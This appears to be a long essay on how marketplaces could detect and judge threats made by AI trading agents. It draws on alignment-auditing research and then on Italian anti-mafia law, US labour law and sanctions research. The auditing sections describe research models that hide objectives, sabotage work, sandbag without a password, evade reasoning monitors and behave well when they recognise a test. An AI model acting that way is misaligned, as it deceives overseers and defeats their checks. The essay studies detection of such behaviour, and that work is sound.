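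Contracts on most blockchains are public, but elsewhere an agent may reveal a commitment to its target but not to an inspector. A harmless program in the enforcer's files therefore doesn't show that the agent made no other commitment, or even that the agent runs that program.

The target, Bob, may have better evidence. A sensible target gives in only if it has some reason to believe that the commitment is real, and it could share that evidence with the enforcer. A copy of the program, with proof that it binds Alice, would be much stronger evidence than Bob's account of what she meant. But Bob has the same reasons to stay silent as any other victim, and without proof of the copy's origin, he could have invented it.

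An enforcer also cannot treat conditional disclosure of private information as a sign of guilt. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives examples in which players reach an efficient outcome only if they can disclose such information conditionally. A firm, for example, might reasonably want to see a partner's commitment before revealing its own costs.

A marketplace that runs the agents' programs itself is better able to detect hidden commitments, because it can keep every program's text and record what each program received about the other. It could also refuse to carry out unregistered commitments, though that wouldn't stop Alice from pressing a button outside the marketplace.

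Making all the programs public would expose more threats, but it would also help agents make threats, because a program can only respond to what it knows about its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues found in simulated prisoner's dilemmas that more information about opponents led to more cooperation. They use cooperation in these games as a model of collusion, so they see the result as a reason to control what agents can learn about one another. An enforcer could do this by collecting the programs without sharing them with other agents. Alice could still send Bob a copy of her program, but he would have no official confirmation that she was running it.

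## Audits of trained models for hidden conditional behaviour

A language model's policy is in its weights, and the accompanying code only does the arithmetic that turns them into text, so no line of code begins "if Bob refuses". Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that security software can scan a model's files for malicious code, but that this doesn't address a conditional instruction the model has learned, such as "if you see this phrase, do this".

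An auditor can also query the model with questions and tasks, search the training data for anything that might have produced the behaviour, or examine the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Anyone who can use an agent can query it, but the other two methods require the developer's cooperation or published files.

An enforcer would want to detect a disposition of the form "if refused, retaliate" before anybody refuses. Researchers developed these methods to find hidden aims and habits, not threats, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether any of the methods could do this.

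### A game with a planted objective

An auditor who finds no hidden behaviour in a model can't tell whether the model has none or the audit missed it. To address this, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) proposed an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which one team builds a model with a known fault and other teams try to discover it. Their model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking (getting high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted), and they trained it further to conceal the objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found it.

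People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same game to a language-model agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for interpreting its activations. The agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

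The training-data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. A marketplace that can only send messages to an agent would have neither. Even with full access, the search would help most when somebody had used written examples to plant a threat. The extortionate agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned from their scores, and their training included no document describing extortion that a search could find.

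### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* extends this approach to many models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others depend on a condition. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at the AI company Anthropic, and another slips messages into its output only when it believes it is producing training data.

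The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving that way. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations produced 56 models.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

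| Tool available besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message in many conversations | 53.2% |
| The investigator supplies the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a general auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

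In the three best conditions, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own, the same three techniques did no better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for this difference between what a tool can reveal and what an agent achieves with it. In two thirds of the runs where the investigator could have the model continue raw text, it never did. In other runs it had the right evidence and misread it. For instance, when the investigator examined a model that cheats on programming tests, the activations pointed to the format of such tests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A stronger investigator would probably make better use of the evidence.

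Success also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2% on models trained with conversations and the stronger concealment training. On the second group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that use activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models and lowered it by about 4 points on the hardest. An enforcer usually won't know how an agent acquired its policy, so it can't tell which of these rates applies. It also can't sanction an agent on one guess out of ten, so its first guess would need to be right.

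The model that favours Anthropic's researchers is the most instructive example of conditional behaviour. Chatting with the model rarely exposed the favouritism, because the investigator had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic, and tools that use activations didn't help. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With the weaker concealment training, this method found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on the other. An auditor could try having a model suspected of extortion write its partner's side of a negotiation, though nobody has tested whether the invented partner's messages would reveal a threat.

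### How a threat differs from a hidden habit

None of the 14 behaviours consists of harming another agent for refusing a demand. Most appear once a user raises the right subject, but to observe retaliation, an auditor has to stage a full interaction with a partner, a demand, a refusal and some means of doing harm. If the agent retaliates, the auditor still has to work out whether it was enforcing a threat or defending itself against one.

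Threats should be easier to find than other hidden behaviours in one respect. A hidden behaviour could have almost any trigger, but an auditor looking for threats already knows to test how the model responds to refusals. A threat also has to make sense to its target, so its condition can't be completely obscure.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe the closest existing audit to this situation in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic while mostly behaving normally elsewhere. A human auditor then examined these versions and two harmless ones without knowing which was which. Petri, a tool Anthropic built to test more behaviours than people can by hand, had produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. The auditor identified all five models correctly within two hours.

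Petri's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always mentioned the sabotage, but this evidence was hard to spot among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other, milder faults. An enforcer that rated agents by their average conduct would probably miss threats in the same way, since an agent that retaliates against one partner may treat hundreds of others well. The enforcer would do better to have a person read the worst transcripts.

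The sabotaging models were easy to detect because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. Treutlein and colleagues conclude from their other tests that such models should be hard to tell from harmless ones without data from the relevant setting. For a trading agent, that data would have to come from realistic deals with realistic partners.

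### How many tests are enough

Suppose an agent retaliates in one test situation in 10,000, and the auditor draws situations at random. If *p* is the probability of seeing retaliation in a single test, then after *n* independent tests

chance of having missed it = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Random tests | Missed at 1 in 1,000 | Missed at 1 in 10,000 | Missed at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
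| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 30,000 | under 0.01% | 5% | 74% |
| 100,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% |

10,000 tests miss this agent's retaliation 37% of the time, and 30,000 miss it 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, an auditor needs about 3/*p* tests for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs at rate *p*. If 30,000 tests find nothing, the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, but not that it is zero. A low rate is also little reassurance if the auditor draws test situations from the agent's past dealings, because few of those dealings will include a refusal if the agent's threat has worked.

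Targeted search can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose an agent retaliates in 1 in 10,000 situations because a partner refuses in one situation in 1,000 and the agent retaliates against one refusal in ten. An auditor who stages only refusals then needs 29 tests, instead of 30,000, for a 95% chance of seeing retaliation. But if the agent retaliates at that rate against only one of its 500 partners, retaliation follows one refusal in 5,000, and the auditor needs about 15,000 staged refusals unless it can guess which partner it is.

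Auditors need to stage each refusal more than once, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74.0% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

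Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way to estimate such rare responses. They alter the model's activations to make the unwanted response more likely, sample from this altered version, and correct for the change. Each response counts in proportion to

probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the alteration makes every hostile reply 1,000 times as likely, raising their total probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Then 500 samples will contain about 50 hostile replies. Each counts as a thousandth of a reply, so the estimate is 0.05 out of 500, or 1 in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 samples would contain no hostile replies about 95% of the time. In the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

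The auditor must already know which behaviour it is looking for, because it uses examples of that behaviour to alter the model and must be able to recognise it in the results. Each estimate also applies to only one prompt, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability by several orders of magnitude. An auditor that never stages a refusal by the partner that matters therefore learns little from a precise estimate for some other partner.

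In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict what larger tests would find. They estimate the probability of a bad response to each test query and track how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. They use 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries. A threat that an agent makes to only one partner could break this assumption, because results from all the other partners may not reveal it.

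### Looking for a response without provoking it

An auditor with access to activations might find a conditional behaviour without meeting its exact condition. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models other prompts and measure how much their activations differ. The clean model has learned to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour, so large differences suggest the suspect is doing something the ordinary prompts did not trigger.

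One of the suspect models studied by Haselhorst and colleagues quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They compared the two models on 518 groups of ten prompts. None of the groups contained the exact trigger, but prompts about Harry Potter in general scored about 6 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and those about obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. A person reading the highest-scoring groups could work out roughly what to try next, though this was easier because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

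The method suits threats in one way, because many situations resemble "Bob refuses", such as haggling, delay and polite disagreement. But it relies on the ordinary prompts not containing the condition. Refusals are common in bargaining, and if the training prompts include them, the clean model may learn to imitate the retaliation too, so that it no longer differs from the suspect. An auditor could leave refusals out, but refusals might then produce a difference even when the agent is harmless. Comparing the suspect with several agents known to be harmless would help to distinguish a threat from a false alarm.

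Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to find an arbitrary memorised trigger, such as a password, from ordinary prompts. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which are much smaller than leading systems. They also warn that failing to find a behaviour doesn't prove that it is absent.

An audit can show that an agent recognises a condition without showing how the agent will respond to it. The models in *LLM Forensics* (2026) switch from English to French or German when given a certain phrase. Some internal features detected the phrase almost perfectly, but features that detect it don't necessarily control the switch. Similarly, internal activity linked to being refused may show only that an agent recognises the refusal, so an auditor who finds such activity should suppress it and check whether the agent's response changes.

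Microsoft's scanner looks for planted triggers by checking whether a model repeats fragments of the examples used to tamper with it, as tampered models tend to do. It also makes use of the fact that an approximate version of a trigger often works. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so it may work less well for retaliation, which would probably vary with the circumstances. It also requires the model's files, which owners of commercial agents may not want to share.

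### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Many models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they act, which can provide the evidence of intent that an enforcer usually lacks. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. An agent that wrote "Bob refused, so I will ruin him as I said I would" would give an auditor a motive, a condition and a response. The auditor should still stage a refusal to see whether the agent acts on it, because a model can write about a plan without following it.

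This evidence has recently become less reliable for at least one leading model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The model's technical report calls the decline in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*.

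OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. Even so, it concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

The decline may continue. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a mid-2025 paper describing written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about Astra's use of looped transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking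 the design further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

The decline mostly affects what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has a retaliation policy, and that harmless agents never write about retaliating. If 90% of retaliatory agents would reveal the policy in their reasoning during the audit, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If only 30% would, finding nothing lowers it to about 7%, which hardly justifies reading the reasoning. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has measured how often agents mention threats in their reasoning.

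An explicit plan to retaliate is strong evidence when it appears. But if an enforcer punished agents for what they wrote, developers would have a reason to change the writing without changing the agents' policies.

### Tests that the agent recognises

The calculations above assume that the agent behaves in a test as it would in a real deal, but some models can tell the difference. During the sabotage audit, one of Treutlein and colleagues' models received an order to release another AI model without permission. In its reasoning, it considered whether the situation was real or a test and noted that refusing might earn it trust, and so more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. The auditor could read this reasoning because nobody had trained the model to hide it. Treutlein and colleagues say that future audits should cover saboteurs that notice tests and behave well during them.

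More testing is a poor remedy when an agent can recognise the tests. If it recognises 90% of staged refusals and does not retaliate against them, 30,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 3,000 unrecognised ones. The chance of missing retaliation that occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000 then rises from 5% to 74%. If the agent recognises every test, adding more will reveal nothing. How much a clean audit shows therefore depends on how realistic the tests are. The auditor should measure that separately, for example by checking whether the agent, or another copy of the same model, can distinguish staged refusals from real ones.

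Real material makes tests harder to recognise. Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs on records of actual work at Anthropic to see whether Petri would produce convincing situations of the same kind. Petri's situations were convincing enough to set off the sabotage. A marketplace could go further and replay real negotiations up to the point where the partner gave in, then have the partner refuse instead. The agent would see an ordinary deal until the last message. The marketplace would need a complete record of each deal, including any tools and data the agent had, and it would have to keep the agent from noticing that the deal was already over.

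Methods that use activations depend less on the agent's cooperation. Haselhorst and colleagues take their measurements after the model reads the prompt and before it begins to answer, so they can flag unusual processing even if the answer would have been harmless. One model they tested deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions unless it sees a password. Multiple-choice questions stood out clearly in the measurements, although the auditor never used the password or looked at an answer. Nobody has shown that this works on an agent that decides partway through a long negotiation whether to punish a refusal.

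## Courts that punish intimidation nobody put into words

For decades, Italian courts have convicted people of using intimidation that nobody put into words, even though witnesses may be too frightened to talk and prosecutors can't test people the way an auditor can test an AI agent, by refusing a copy's requests thousands of times and watching how it responds. The courts rely on an article of the criminal code written for groups so feared that they seldom need to threaten anyone. They still disagree about how much a reputation can prove.

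### Article 416-bis

Before 1982, Italian prosecutors had to charge mafia members with ordinary criminal association, which means joining with at least two other people to commit crimes. According to RUSI, a British defence think tank, this offence proved unsuitable for an organisation as large and complex as the mafia. Parliament therefore added Article 416-bis, which defines a mafia-type association by its methods and aims.

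In the English translation of the code, *Approval of the final text of the Criminal Code* (1930, amended to May 2020), an association is of this type when its members "avail themselves of the force of intimidation" of their bond and the resulting subjection and silence. They must do so for one of several purposes, such as committing crimes, controlling businesses or public contracts, gaining unjust advantages or interfering with elections. Membership alone carries 10 to 15 years in prison, compared with one to five for ordinary criminal association.

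Sicignano (2021), in *The Case of “Mafia Capitale”*, reports how a Rome court defined the main elements. The force of intimidation is the group's ability to cause fear through its steady readiness to coerce. Subjection is the psychological submission of potential victims who see the danger as serious and inescapable. The silence, or *omertà*, is a general refusal to cooperate with the justice system, usually through false or evasive testimony. The fear must also come from the bond among members, so that a victim gives in to the whole group and not just to the person he is dealing with.

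The definition doesn't mention a stated threat. Italy's highest ordinary court, the Court of Cassation, held in a 1993 ruling that Sicignano quotes that members can "avail themselves" of intimidation just by exploiting the group's existing power to intimidate. Italian lawyers give the example of a mafia boss who bids for a public contract and sees every other bidder withdraw. The threat is entirely tacit, because the boss has done only what an honest contractor might do.

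In 2001 Italy's Court of Cassation considered a Chinese group in Florence whose victims were living in the country illegally. It held that a group needs less force to intimidate a community that is less able to turn to the state for help. Trading agents with nowhere to complain would also be easier to intimidate.

### What prosecutors offer as proof

Past violence is the most direct evidence of a group's power to intimidate, though it may have been committed years before by earlier members, against other people. Prosecutors can also show that the group has a criminal reputation or a lasting structure, or that victims behave as if they were afraid. The Court of Cassation relied partly on structure in the trial of a group in Emilia, in northern Italy, that belonged to the 'ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in the far south. According to *Mafie delocalizzate*, the court cited the group's long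 presence in the area, its large organisation and its hierarchy.

Victims' conduct is harder to interpret. A bidder may withdraw because he is frightened or because he has found better work. If nobody complains, the victims may be too afraid to speak, or there may be no victims. An unexplained concession therefore proves little unless prosecutors also show that the person who conceded knew whom he was dealing with and had something to fear.

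### The silent mafia

Since the early 2000s, courts have had to decide whether the article covers new 'ndrangheta cells in northern Italy and abroad. Such a cell may be what lawyers call a silent mafia, which has the parent group's ranks, rituals and rules but has not threatened anyone nearby.

The members of one cell, in Frauenfeld, Switzerland, came from Fabrizia, a small town in Calabria. To show that the cell belonged to the 'ndrangheta, prosecutors relied partly on a collection one member had organised for the boss in Fabrizia, who was short of money. The 'ndrangheta's governing body had also settled a dispute between the Frauenfeld cell and another in Singen, Germany. An appeal court in Calabria treated the link to the parent group as decisive by itself, although it also found striking signs of mafia conduct in Switzerland.

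The Court of Cassation has ruled both ways on such cells. On the strict reading, prosecutors must show that the cell has gained a real power to intimidate where it operates. In the 2012 Barbaro case, the court held that the word "avail" requires some positive conduct. A slightly looser 2013 ruling accepted that prosecutors might not need to show specific acts of intimidation if they could prove the cell's criminal reputation in some other way.

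On the broad reading, a branch's link to its parent is enough. In the Romeo case, also in 2012, the court held that this link allows judges to presume a danger to public order. In the 2015 Bandiera case, it distinguished new groups from branches of old ones. Prosecutors must prove every element against an independent group, but a branch shares all the features of its parent, including its power to intimidate.

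The court has justified the broad reading in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In another 2012 ruling, it reasoned that some regions resist mafia methods for historical and cultural reasons, so requiring local proof would make convictions there impossible. In Bandiera, it reasoned that everyone now knows how ruthless the 'ndrangheta is, so local proof is unnecessary. If northerners don't react to the group's reputation, the cell lacks the power that the article punishes. If they do, prosecutors should be able to find some evidence of their fear. Prosecutors in the Minotauro trial proved that cells in Piedmont had used mafia methods, so the strict reading doesn't make convictions in the north impossible.

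Lower courts disagreed as well. Visconti (2014) describes a case in southern Piedmont in which the trial court regarded the cell as a kind of franchise that had not yet done any harm, while the appeal court considered it dormant but already dangerous. An enforcer would face the same choice with an agent that has a policy of retaliation but has never dealt with anyone who knows about it.

In 2015 and again in 2019, judges asked the Court of Cassation's United Sections, which resolve conflicts between its divisions, to settle the question. Both times the court's leadership sent the case back and denied that there was a conflict. The 2015 order required an actual, not merely potential, power to intimidate, but added that a group could exert it merely by existing, so each side could find support in the order. The 2019 order also required an actual power, but allowed prosecutors to prove it for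 a branch by showing that the branch's link to the parent group was widely known.

The 2019 formula is more useful to an enforcer than either extreme. Under it, reputation is evidence of intimidation, not a substitute for it. Courts also consider what people near the cell knew, because a link they don't know about can't frighten them, even if investigators can prove it.

The formula didn't end the disagreement. In 2021, in a case about initiation rituals, the United Sections said that a group must have shown that it possesses intimidating force and must have used it. But in December 2022, in a case about a 'ndrangheta cell in Rome, the court wrote that the parent's fame guaranteed the oppressive effect and made proof of intimidation unnecessary, though it also pointed to signs that the cell had used mafia methods. A 2024 ruling on a cell active in the stone quarries near Trento was similarly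 inconsistent. The court has been stricter with groups that have no famous Italian parent. In 2023 it required proof that people in Italy could perceive the intimidating power of a branch of the Nigerian organisation Black Axe, and the defendants were acquitted of mafia association.

### Why "Mafia Capitale" was not a mafia

In 2014 police in Rome arrested 37 people in an investigation known as Mafia Capitale. Prosecutors said Massimo Carminati, a former far-right terrorist, and Salvatore Buzzi, who ran a network of cooperatives, headed a single mafia-type association. It collected debts by extortion and won public contracts for waste collection, parks and refugee centres, mostly through bribery.

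The trial court convicted most of the defendants in 2017 but found two ordinary criminal groups, not a mafia. In 2018 an appeal court found a single mafia. The Court of Cassation restored the trial court's view in October 2019 and published its reasons in June 2020.

The Corte di Cassazione, in *Cassazione penale sez. VI* (2020), describes how the two lower courts drew opposite conclusions from a contractor's withdrawal from a tender to maintain the gardens of Rome's historic villas. The trial court thought he withdrew because he knew he had broken an agreement to share out such contracts, while the appeal court thought he was afraid of intruding on business reserved for Buzzi. The appeal court also treated it as *omertà* that no victim of extortion had gone to the police and no official had reported the irregularities. But an official who has taken a bribe has his own reason to keep quiet.

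The appeal court also observed that the cooperatives' revenue rose considerably after Carminati and Buzzi joined forces. That outcome is consistent with either bribery or fear.

According to Sicignano, the Court of Cassation held that a group must actually use its intimidating force, and that being willing to use it is not enough. The fear must also come from the association rather than from one notorious member, so it should survive if the police identify and isolate that member. The contracts in Rome came mainly from corrupt deals between willing parties who all gained from them, which the court considered incompatible with subjection. Amarelli and Visconti (2020), in *Da ‘mafia capitale’ a ‘capitale corrotta’*, call the reasoning linear and rigorous.

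An enforcer could adapt these reasons to check suspicious dealings between agents. If the agent that conceded got something valuable in return, a bribe or an ordinary trade is more likely than a threat. If partners keep conceding after a feared agent's owner replaces it, they probably fear the owner or its other agents. If they stop, they feared only that agent. It would still be a suspect under a ban on threats, because such a ban need not require that a group be involved.

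### When a prediction is a threat

Article 416-bis deals with groups that don't need to say anything to intimidate people, while American labour law deals with employers who phrase threats as forecasts. Workers have a legal right to form a union, and employers may not threaten them for doing so, but employers may give their opinion of unions.

The U.S. Supreme Court separated forecasts from threats in 1969, in *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* An employer may predict how a union would affect the company if the prediction rests on objective fact and concerns "demonstrably probable consequences beyond his control". The court added that judges must consider such statements in the context of labour relations, because employees who depend on the speaker for their wages have reason to take a hint seriously.

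VanHofwegen's *National Labor Relations Board v. Gissel Packing Co* recounts that the president of the Sinclair Company, one of the employers, claimed a union would close the plant for good and blamed unions, without any basis, for the closure of nearby plants. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the labour board that these statements were threats of retaliation, not predictions of economic consequences.

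Later that year the First Circuit, in *National Labor Relations Board v. C. J. Pearson Co.* (1969), explained that an employer's prediction can break the rule in two ways. If it implies that the employer would deliberately cause unnecessary harm, it is a threat of retaliation. If it says without evidence that harm from outside causes is likely, it is still improper, but it is not a threat of retaliation. This distinction would help an enforcer that wants to penalise false warnings less severely than threats.

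### "We will stop supplying you"

Suppose Alice's agent sells data storage to Bob, who competes with her in the south and plans to expand to the north. The agent writes to him, "If you open in the north, we will stop supplying you." The sentence is worded as a threat, but whether it counts as one under the *Gissel* test depends on facts that it doesn't contain.

| What the records show | Result under the *Gissel* test |
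|---|---|
| Alice's storage is full, and supplying Bob's expanded business would overload it | Prediction |
| Alice has plenty of spare storage and profits from selling it to Bob | Threat |
| The company that supplies Alice forbids her to serve anyone who sells in the north | Prediction, unless Alice asked for that term |
| Alice says her own supplier will probably cut her off, but has no evidence | Improper, but not a retaliatory threat |

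An enforcer could settle most of these cases by checking stock levels, contracts and costs, without asking what the agent meant. It could also run a copy of Alice's agent in a simulated market with ample storage and let Bob expand. If the agent still cuts him off, a shortage isn't its reason. This test uses a forced deviation to check an excuse, and a court couldn't run it on a person such as the president of the Sinclair Company.

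The phrase "beyond his control" has to be applied more carefully to software. If Alice has already deployed a smart contract that cuts Bob off when he expands, her agent's message is a truthful warning about a cutoff that neither she nor her agent can stop. The enforcer should therefore ask whether Alice had control when she made the commitment, and whether she had a business reason for it apart from its effect on Bob.

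*Gissel* also makes an exception for an employer that tells workers it has already decided to close the plant if they unionise. An enforcer should leave this exception out of rules for AI agents, because it would protect any threat backed by a binding commitment.

The test works in labour law partly because the statute sets the baseline by giving workers the right to organise. Bob has no right to expand into the north unless the marketplace gives him one. If it doesn't, Alice could reply that she may choose her customers and that losing a supplier is an ordinary risk of competing with one. To use *Gissel*, a marketplace would first have to list the choices that no agent may punish, such as entering a market, changing suppliers or filing a complaint.

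The test also requires a statement. If Bob cancels his plans to expand because Alice cut off the last three customers who expanded, Alice has made no prediction to examine, and the enforcer must rely on the kind of evidence that Italian prosecutors use.

### What it costs to rely on reputation

An enforcer that didn't consider evidence of reputation would catch mostly threateners that are new or clumsy. An agent that has publicly ruined one partner might intimidate others for years afterward, and the more widely it is feared, the less it has to say. A rule that required a message or a recent act of retaliation would therefore protect the most successful threateners most.

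But reputation depends on what other people believe, and they may be wrong. An agent can become feared because of a misreported accident, a competitor's rumour or a stranger's use of the same model. If the enforcer announces an investigation, partners may also become more afraid of the agent and concede more, and those concessions would look like further evidence of intimidation.

Italian critics of the silent-mafia convictions object that the convictions can hold one person responsible for violence that other people committed long ago and far away. This objection is weaker for copies of an agent that share an owner, a model and a set of instructions, because what one copy did is good evidence of what the others would do. It is stronger for agents that share only a base model, because their owners may have given them different instructions, and fear of one agent is then weak evidence of another's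 policy. An enforcer that convicted an agent on this resemblance alone would repeat the broad reading of Article 416-bis without even the link to a parent group.

A marketplace could measure the effect of an agent's reputation by hiding its name from the other parties in a random half of its deals. Suppose competitors withdraw from 5% of tenders when they don't know that the agent is bidding and from 20% when they do. About three quarters of the withdrawals in the named tenders would be due to its name. This wouldn't show that competitors were afraid, since a bidder famous for low prices would have the same effect. The enforcer would also need to check whether the competitors who withdrew knew of any past retaliation, and whether they could have won those tenders.

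Even well-founded fear of an agent doesn't show that it still has a policy of retaliation. Its owner may have retrained it since the incident, in which case it benefits from a threat it would no longer carry out. The fairest response might be to let the agent counter its reputation by depositing money that it would lose if it harmed a partner for refusing a demand. An innocent agent would have little reason to decline if the deposit were affordable and the rules for losing it were clear. If an agent that does make threats accepted, its partners would have less reason to believe them.

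Italian law punishes mafia membership so heavily that a mistake about reputation can send someone to prison for a decade. An enforcer overseeing AI agents could instead inspect an agent or require a deposit on the basis of reputation alone, but suspend it only with evidence that it had used that reputation to intimidate.

Owners would also want to know in advance what the rule covers. Castellaneta's *Mafia mould also for criminal associations where there is omertà and intimidation* reports a challenge to Article 416-bis on this ground by a member of the Casamonica clan, a group from the Rome area with no parent mafia. He argued that the courts had extended the article to small new groups only after he had acted. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights rejected his application. The article already covered "other associations", and the court found the new interpretation reasonably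 foreseeable. A marketplace could avoid most of this argument by publishing a list of the kinds of evidence it will accept.

### Witnesses and records

The Rome case depended heavily on testimony. Giustizia Insieme's *Mafia Capitale* points out that the trial judges heard the witnesses and victims in person before concluding that the group's bond did not produce enough intimidation to cause subjection. Agents leave far more complete records than people do, so an enforcer could establish several elements of the offence with little testimony.

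| Element | What records of agents could show | What would still need a human witness |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | Common owner, model, instructions and payments | Informal arrangements between owners |
| Force of intimidation | Past retaliation, and which partners knew of it | Threats made outside the marketplace |
| Subjection | Concessions that disappear when the agent's name is hidden | Why an owner told its agent to give in |
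| Silence | Fewer complaints than similar dealings usually produce | Whether the owners are afraid or satisfied |
| Use for gain | What the agent won after each concession | What its owner intended, if the rule requires intent |

Records are most useful as evidence of the bond and of past retaliation. They are also better than testimony for establishing what a partner knew, because a log can show whether the partner looked up the agent's history before conceding.

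To test for subjection, the enforcer could run a copy of Bob's agent from the moment before it conceded, with every mention of Alice's past removed, which no court can do with a human target. If the copy usually refuses where the original usually conceded, Alice's history probably made the difference. The enforcer then wouldn't have to rely on the agent's own account, but it would still have to show that Alice meant to exploit the agent's fear, if the rule requires that.

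The method fails when a person, rather than an agent, is afraid. Bob may have heard at a trade fair what happened to Carol and told his agent never to bid against Alice. His agent would obey, and so would a copy that knew nothing of Alice's past. The log would contain an ordinary business instruction, and only Bob could explain why he gave it.

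## Sanctions and secret treaties between states

Governments that give in to a threat have reasons to hide it, as frightened bidders and witnesses do, and this distorts research on economic sanctions. For decades, researchers studying how often sanctions change a government's policy mostly counted the sanctions that governments had imposed, which left out every case in which the threat alone was enough.

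### The sanctions nobody had to impose

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) argued that studying only the sanctions governments impose makes economic coercion look weaker than it is. Both sides lose trade under sanctions, so both do better if they settle before the sanctions start. A target that would rather concede than endure sanctions should concede as soon as it believes the threat, and a government that would rather keep trading than impose sanctions should not threaten them. If both governments knew each other's preferences and could divide the disputed issue in any proportion, every threat would succeed and neither would impose sanctions.

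Theorists have several explanations for why governments end up imposing sanctions. The target may doubt that the sender is serious. Either side may fear that conceding now will weaken it in later disputes, or the issue may leave no room for compromise. The models that Drezner reviews differ on which explanation matters most, but they all predict more success at the threat stage than after sanctions begin.

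The standard dataset, compiled by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, put the success rate of sanctions at 34% for 1900 to 1990, but it could hardly test this prediction because only five of its 116 cases ended with a threat. Threats over security are hard to collect, since the documents are often classified and neither government wants publicity. The target doesn't want to admit that it yielded, and the sender may want to protect its victory or avoid embarrassing an ally.

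Drezner therefore looked for disputes in which threats leave a written record. American officials follow formal procedures when they threaten sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental protection. He combined three existing collections of these disputes, for 195 cases in all. Their compilers had counted a concession as significant only if the target kept its promise.

| What the United States demanded | Significant concessions after a threat alone | Significant concessions after sanctions |
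|---|---|---|
| Lower trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Better labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
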